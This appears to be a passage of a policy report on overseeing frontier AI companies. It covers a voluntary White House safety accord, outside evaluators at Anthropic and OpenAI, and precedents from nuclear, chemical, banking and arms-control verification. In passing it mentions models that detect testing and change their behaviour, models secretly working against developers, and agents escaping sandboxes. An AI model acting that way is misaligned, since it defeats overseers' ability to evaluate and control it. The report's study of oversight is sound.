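On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a short document about the safety of frontier models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the term does not carry the stricter meaning that researchers give to "superintelligence".

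The signatories say that every company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, especially where cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats are concerned, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
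2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four layers into law.

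Each company picks its own auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a common standard for audits. They have no duty to publish the auditors' findings or report them to the government. A company that abandoned all four layers would face no penalty. Sanger credits the companies with agreeing to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle, but the passage that Republic World quotes provides only for an auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments.

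A former US official who worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) offers a useful test in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS can require companies to reduce the national security risks of a foreign investment. By law, any agreement it makes with a company for this purpose must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

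An agreement is effective if keeping it would reduce the danger. The Accord might be effective against some dangers, since better internal controls could prevent another attack like the one in July. But the former official points out that the Accord leaves companies with the same commercial reasons to keep advancing capabilities, so a company could keep every promise and still race its competitors.

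Verifying compliance would be difficult because the wording is loose. An outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but not whether its controls are "robust", because the signatories never define the word. The former official says a government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, since nothing a company did could show such statements to be false. The signatories use the firmer "will" only when they promise to meet regularly.

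The outside auditors could do some of the monitoring after the Accord's signing, but they work for the company that chose them and don't have to tell anyone else what they find. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The signatories argue that the Accord starts good practices now and leaves room for more. They say they will apply the controls whether or not a law requires them. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", Basu reports, while Huang argued that companies earn trust by being safe, so safety need not hold back innovation. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that accepting responsibility in this way was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

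Sanger thinks Sacks is right about how long international agreements take. But a country does not need a treaty to regulate its own companies. Buchanan, who has done consulting work for Anthropic and other AI companies, says AI's rapid progress since 2023 has made the need for federal action even clearer.

It is unclear how much the Accord changed. According to Sanger, many of the executives who signed it were already doing what it describes. But when OpenAI let outside assessors in seven weeks later, it said that this supported its commitments under the Accord. People inside and outside a company can cite a public promise even if nobody can enforce it.

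### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had taken the first step of Amodei's plan. Six METR employees now work there with roughly the access he had proposed, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, which is the design of the network before training. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a good enough reason.

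The publication rules also largely match the proposal, so Anthropic can require limited cuts but cannot veto a finding. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest, and other evaluators get less access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier get less information, look into a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

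Anthropic says that evaluators must hold no shares in the company and must not depend on it for money or operations, but it still chooses them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, and that they will miss things because they have to read internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the oversight that people had asked for. They can both be right, since METR will see far more than outsiders did before, but still only a fraction of what there is to see. METR, a non-profit, can afford to grow, as it reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

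A separate METR investigation illustrates what deep access can produce. METR spent months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range was wide, from about 1.3 to three times as fast. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the increase at 1.5 times or more. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's role in the research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

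The public learned something important about the process that Amodei wants to slow down. But Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR wrote that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing from the public version. Information about how a company does its research is likely to be both a trade secret and the best evidence of how fast that research is moving. Readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing all the evidence, which a foreign government might be unwilling to do.

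### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had already let outsiders in on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI computers that never left the building. They found several flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed these in the safeguards it uses, but the researchers have not checked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently reveal that OpenAI had removed something.

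On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; needs approval for substantive talks with most employees |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably its monitoring | The first assessment covers that one run |
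| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors may see training data, monitoring records and unreleased versions of models when their work requires it. The publication terms are also better than in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research, which announced its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to remove confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

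But the arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will see results only for models OpenAI has already released, though many of the risks that worry supporters of pacing arise earlier, while a company is using a new model for its own research.

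Limited access to staff is another weakness. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees are useful because they tell assessors what the assessors are missing. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees from reporting anything unwelcome.

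Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but thinks it plainly does not fulfil Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the Accord and did not mention the stronger promise of September.

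Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly abandon. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

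The companies do have a reason to be cautious about giving assessors access. An assessor who moves between rival companies could carry secrets from one to another, and assessors can be hacked. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. thezvi explains the limits on access at both Anthropic and OpenAI by noting that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

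Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even complete access to a model's weights and training records may not reveal how it would act outside tests, because recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. This is one reason for Apollo to look at training and everyday internal use as well as at tests. Rost also borrows a demanding standard of accountability from political theory, under which outsiders must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences. Evaluators can partly meet the first requirement, and Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, but none of the four assessors can impose a consequence beyond bad publicity.

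OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader access, but they have not yet agreed on the details.

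## What have other industries shown about self-regulation backed by governments?

Private and public rules have worked side by side for decades in nuclear power, chemicals and banking, whereas AI companies have only just begun to let in outside evaluators. Supporters of self-regulation most like to cite the American nuclear industry, whose operators always knew that a federal agency could close their plants.

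### Grading nuclear plants

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the government to set strict standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". By December, the utilities that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit they fund according to how many reactors each owns.

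The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in 2011. INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched the staff at work and in simulator exercises, and they avoided checklists so that plants would not treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

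INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, its president privately told the chief executives of all 26 utilities every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At dinner, in front of the other guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, about 40% of the total.

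Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, thought INPO succeeded mainly because chief executives were involved. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), he said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

Executives cared about each other's nuclear plants because they expected that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this feeling. AI companies also share a reputation, but American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices that regulators approved, so an executive who lent engineers to a struggling plant was not helping a competitor take customers.

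### The insurer and the regulator

Utilities could not ignore a bad grade from INPO, partly because it affected their insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and the cost of interruptions. The oil spill commission reported that NEIL could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for plants with good ones. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing its cover.

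AI has no equivalent of NEIL. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a specialised insurer, ideally jointly owned. Such an insurer would have a reason to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, does not expect this to happen without a legal requirement. Insurance also carries a risk of moral hazard, because an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. The insurer's inspections therefore have to more than offset this effect.

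INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors and can fine their owners. Their most famous joint case began in December 1984, when INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and a series of letters, but the company's answers did not satisfy it. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

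INPO had no legal power to close Peach Bottom, and it needed years and an NRC order to get what it wanted. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC, in turn, gained a second group of experts who knew how good plants were run and whom the company could not dismiss as ignorant outsiders.

INPO keeps its evaluations from the public. This worried two members of Congress, who asked GAO, the government's auditor, whether the NRC was leaving its own job to the industry. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) reported no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

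GAO did find two ways the industry's work had displaced the government's. In 1982 the NRC cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. And about 12 times in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. As a result, people living near the plants might not have known about faulty valves or poor maintenance that the operators knew about.

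INPO's officials argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid and lead utilities to concentrate on defending themselves and meeting the legal minimum. They may well be right, but that justifies secrecy only if someone with power over the plant sees the results. By contrast, METR's evaluators at Anthropic have publicity but no regulator to back them.

It is hard to say how much INPO contributed to safety. The oil spill commission credited it with helping the industry reduce emergency shutdowns and cut its rate of radiation accidents to about a sixth of the 1980s level. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the utilities gained decades of experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. INPO and the NRC also both missed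 damage that had built up over years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

### When the industry's body is also its lobbyist

The American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote safety standards for the US oil industry, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already manage. The Interior Department had based its own rules on those standards, so federal regulation was weak too. When the rig exploded in April 2010, there were no meaningful federal rules for cementing a well or testing the cement.

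The American Petroleum Institute (API) spent years resisting a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system, though many of the same companies already worked under such a rule in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones.

The commission thought an INPO for oil was worth trying, but expected difficulties. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists several: the oil industry has many more companies than nuclear power, they use more varied technology, they worry about exposing proprietary information, and meetings of rival executives raise antitrust concerns. The companies created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside API.

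AI companies share the last two difficulties, and they lobby on the rules they help to write. Companies need the government's permission to drill offshore or run a reactor, and the government can withhold it, but an American company needs no licence to train a frontier model.

### Nuclear operators across the Cold War divide

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 persuaded nuclear operators elsewhere that they could not ignore Soviet plants. On 15 May 1989, operators from 31 countries met in Moscow to sign the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They wanted to exchange information faster, build a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that they modelled many of WANO's programmes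 on INPO's. They opened regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments had negotiated two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on helping them afterwards. The IAEA, better known for checking that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also sent safety teams to plants whose governments invited them. But states did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. It requires each member to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. Members must also report regularly on the safety of their plants so that other members can question them, but the convention sets no penalties.

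Operators could move faster than governments because less was at stake when they talked. An American official who called a Soviet reactor unsafe would have been making a political accusation. An American engineer could say the same thing in private to a Soviet plant manager without having to settle their governments' differences. The manager had similar problems and could act on the advice.

Political change also helped the operators. The Soviet government under Mikhail Gorbachev was already opening up when it allowed the meeting in Moscow. The operators built the organisation during the Cold War but did most of the intrusive work after it. WANO's *Our history* records that a WANO team carried out the first peer review in 1992, at Hungary's Paks plant. By then Hungary had held free elections and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

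WANO has lasted and now connects 115 operators in 34 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Its reviews did not prevent the 2011 Fukushima accident, after which WANO made the reviews more frequent and added preparation for emergencies. Politics has also affected WANO. In July 2022, a few months after Russian troops occupied the Chornobyl site, the plant moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022).

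American and Chinese AI companies could draw on the history of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when working out how to warn each other of accidents. If one company discovers how its agents escaped from a sandbox, the others could fix the same weakness without anyone giving up a lead. But WANO's history offers little guidance on pacing AI development, which requires companies to give something up. Nuclear operators shared ways to make plants safer and more reliable, which benefited every member, and never asked each other to generate less electricity.

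### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public did not distinguish much between Union Carbide and other chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes across American industries and found that trade associations imposed them only where the public thought an industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

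The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, four years after Canadian companies had started it, and required every member to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what functions companies should have and what kinds of goals they should set, but did not limit how much pollution they could emit. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

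King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants must report their emissions. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

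They first added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by its danger. They based the weights on the smallest accidental spill that a company has to report, which is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones. A pound of the most toxic substances therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the fairly harmless ones. They then calculated how much a plant of the same size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's score was the average across its plants, weighted by size.

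Companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier, larger or better known. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, membership made no significant difference. They therefore advised caution about saying that the programme had made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

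The study has a weakness that King and Lenox partly acknowledged. Companies that join a programme may differ from the others in ways that affect their pollution. For example, companies that find it hard to reduce emissions might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Comparing each company with itself over time avoids this problem, but relies on the few that joined or left during the period. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of a paper published in 2013, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to isolate the effect of joining by looking at pressures on a company's other plants. They also found no average reduction in pollution. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants emitted 7 to 9% more toxic air pollution for their size than comparable plants.

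The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another method gave a much smaller estimate, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but also pointed to a real benefit.

One possible reason is that an explosion hurts the company as well as its neighbours and makes the news, while routine emissions harm the company less and get less coverage. This supports the expectation that AI companies will police break-ins by their agents better than they police the speed of automated research.

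A programme can also protect an industry's reputation without changing much else. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after Responsible Care began. The companies wanted this protection, but it also gives them less reason to monitor each other.

From 2005 the association required outside certification, which critics had called for, but this does not seem to have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results are discouraging for the White House Accord,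 which also relies on outside auditors, because a company may have a safety system that an auditor can confirm and still get the same results as before.

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists three features that successful programmes share, all of which INPO had. These programmes use pressure from governments or campaigners to discipline members, judge compliance impartially, and have a forum for changing the rules.

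### Inspecting chemical plants without stealing their secrets

The same Chemical Manufacturers Association helped to design a much stricter system under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients have everyday uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. A treaty that covered only military sites would have left a gap, so inspectors needed access to commercial plants too.

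Chemical companies worried that inspectors would pass their recipes to competitors. During the 1980s, industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and companies in several countries opened their plants for trial inspections. The trials let both sides find out the minimum access inspectors needed. In 1989, industry representatives met with governments in Canberra and declared the industry's support for a ban on chemical weapons.

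The Convention divides chemicals into lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Companies declare what they make to their governments, which pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors then visit a selection of plants:

| | Schedule 2 chemicals | Schedule 3 chemicals |
|---|---|---|
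| Typical use | Made in modest amounts for specialised products | Made in large amounts, such as phosgene for plastics |
| Notice before inspectors arrive | At least 48 hours | At least 120 hours |
| Longest normal visit | 96 hours | 24 hours |

The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, and its staff must keep that information confidential. A member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, even an undeclared one. The Convention then allows "managed access", which lets the hosts remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The hosts can also limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a listed chemical.

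The American association campaigned for the treaty in the Senate. Countries that join the treaty have to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. Congress then weakened it by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and by forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country.

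The inspection system under the Chemical Weapons Convention has important limits. Routine inspections cover only the plants that states have declared, and no state asked for a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons several times after Syria joined in 2013.

Managed access is probably the most useful part of this history for AI, because it lets inspectors answer a narrow question without seeing everything else. But chemical companies could easily accept a ban on chemical weapons because they earned almost nothing from making them, whereas a limit on the pace of AI development would hold back the very capabilities that AI companies sell.

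### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies were selling for use in refrigerators and spray cans and which were destroying the ozone layer. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986. It expected the United States to restrict CFCs sooner or later, and an international rule would also bind its foreign competitors. It had also researched substitutes, which it could sell once CFCs disappeared.

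Members of the Montreal Protocol made it costly to stay out by refusing to buy CFCs from countries that had not joined and, later, refusing to sell to them. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries stop using CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Scientists could check the results without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and the following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted, and emissions fell.

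The United States could offer or refuse AI chips roughly as the protocol's members used trade, but its export controls now aim to keep China behind rather than to reward it for joining an agreement. AI lacks the other two advantages, because a company that slows down has no substitute for a better model, and training releases nothing into the air that would reveal what kind of model is being trained.

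### Do bank examiners side with the banks?

The Federal Reserve and another federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, station teams of examiners inside the largest American banks. Examiners can demand documents that the public never sees, and the supervisors can act on what they find. From 2018 to 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 because the bank had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission. Supporters of pacing AI development can cite this as a precedent, since the regulator held back one company's growth while the company stayed in business.

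Examiners who spend years in a bank may come to see things as its managers do, a form of regulatory capture. After the financial crisis of 2008, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a professor of finance, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. The people he interviewed in 2009 described a culture of deference to the banks and a reluctance to speak up. Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed anxious not to offend the bank. The New York Federal Reserve dismissed her in 2012. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court rejected her lawsuit.

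Supervisors can also see a problem and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had been too slow to force the bank to act.

Studies of larger numbers of banks are more favourable to examiners. Supervisors pay more attention to a bank if it is among the largest in its district. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared banks that received this extra attention with similar banks elsewhere, and found that they took fewer risks and did not grow more slowly. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that savings institutions in one American region took more risks after an office move in the 1980s caused the region to lose many of its examiners. Examiners therefore seem to make banks safer, even if some get too close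 to the people they supervise.

An examiner's employer also affects how strict the examiner is. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared federal and state supervisors, who take turns examining many of the same American banks, and found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. State supervisors may be more lenient because they worry about the local economy and because some depend on fees from banks that can switch to a federal charter. An AI evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back is in an even weaker position to be strict.

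Governments have learned to limit these pressures. They move lead examiners to another bank after some years, and American law makes senior examiners wait a year before they take a job at a bank they supervised. AI companies and evaluators could copy both rules without waiting for a law.

American investment banks also tried something closer to the AI companies' current promises. Under a voluntary programme that began in 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market. He called it "fundamentally flawed", as the oil spill commission recalls.

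The commission was more positive about aviation, where engineers on Boeing's payroll approved technical work on behalf of the federal regulator. It called this a good example of sharing experts. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the regulator had delegated too much to the company.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

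INPO had nearly all the conditions that favour self-regulation, and AI companies have only some of them. The last row in the table matters most for pacing, because companies in these industries never voluntarily let competitors gain on them for long.

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| A visible accident | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal each led to a new industry programme | Partly. The attack on Hugging Face led to pauses and outside assessments, but it did little damage |
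| A shared reputation | Nuclear operators expected to suffer for each other's accidents | Partly. The public may blame the whole industry for one company's agents, but companies also compete by claiming to be safer than the others |
| An insurer or regulator able to punish | NEIL could withdraw cover, the NRC could close a plant, and the Federal Reserve could stop a bank from growing | Mostly no in the United States, where developers need no licence and have no joint insurer. California has sued OpenAI, but only after the damage |
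| Few companies | INPO could gather 26 chief executives in one room | Yes at the frontier, where six companies signed the Accord. Less so worldwide, because Chinese developers are only months behind |
| Low secrecy | Nuclear operators could describe a faulty valve without helping a competitor | No. Training methods are valuable to rival companies and rival states. Managed access might reduce the problem |
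| Little to lose by complying | Utilities had separate territories, chemical companies did not live off weapons, and DuPont had substitutes to sell | No for a limit on speed. Closer to yes for sharing reports of accidents and fixing common weaknesses |

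## How did rival states verify limits on weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed international control of nuclear weapons in 1946. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and their inspectors began visiting each other's missile bases in 1988. For most of that time, they could not agree on how to check each other's compliance.

### Inspect first or disarm first?

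In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government that inspections alone could not stop countries from building atomic bombs. Power stations and bombs need much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. The committee proposed that an international authority should own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant. If inspectors found such a plant that the authority did not own, its existence would prove a violation, whatever its operators said it was for.

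Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. His version added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls.

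Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the Americans still had a monopoly. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. The UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

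Stalin might have rejected any plan, even one with a better sequence of steps. But an AI agreement would raise the same sequencing problem if China had to admit inspectors while American companies kept their whole lead, or if American companies had to slow down before inspectors reached China.

### Counting silos from space

By the early 1970s, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos from orbit. Negotiators use the term "national technical means" for satellites, signals intelligence and other tools a state uses to watch another from outside.

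The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Neither agreement provided for inspections. Both countries promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance, or to impede those checks through deliberate concealment.

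The negotiators limited launchers because satellite images could be used to count silos but did not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads rose while the freeze on launchers held.

A proposal to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, and political scientists disagree about what changed over the next eight years. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, think changes in the missiles mattered more. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme and its weapons, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch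 centres. The Americans could now tell them apart and stopped asking for inspections.

The two explanations are compatible, but only the second suggests that states can make an agreement easier to verify by making the permitted activity look different from the forbidden one. For AI, they might require companies to train new models and serve customers in separate data centres.

Satellites also revealed a violation. In 1983, the United States spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar broke the treaty, then admitted it in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Detection worked well, but the admission came six years later. That delay was tolerable for a radar still under construction, but might not be for an AI model that could be ready in months.

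### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites could not do the same for intermediate-range missiles, which were smaller and travelled on trucks, often at night. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, expecting the Americans to use them for spying. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American stealth technology and radar.

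The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, and gave each other's inspectors five kinds of access:

| Inspection | Purpose | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the numbers each side had declared | At the start |
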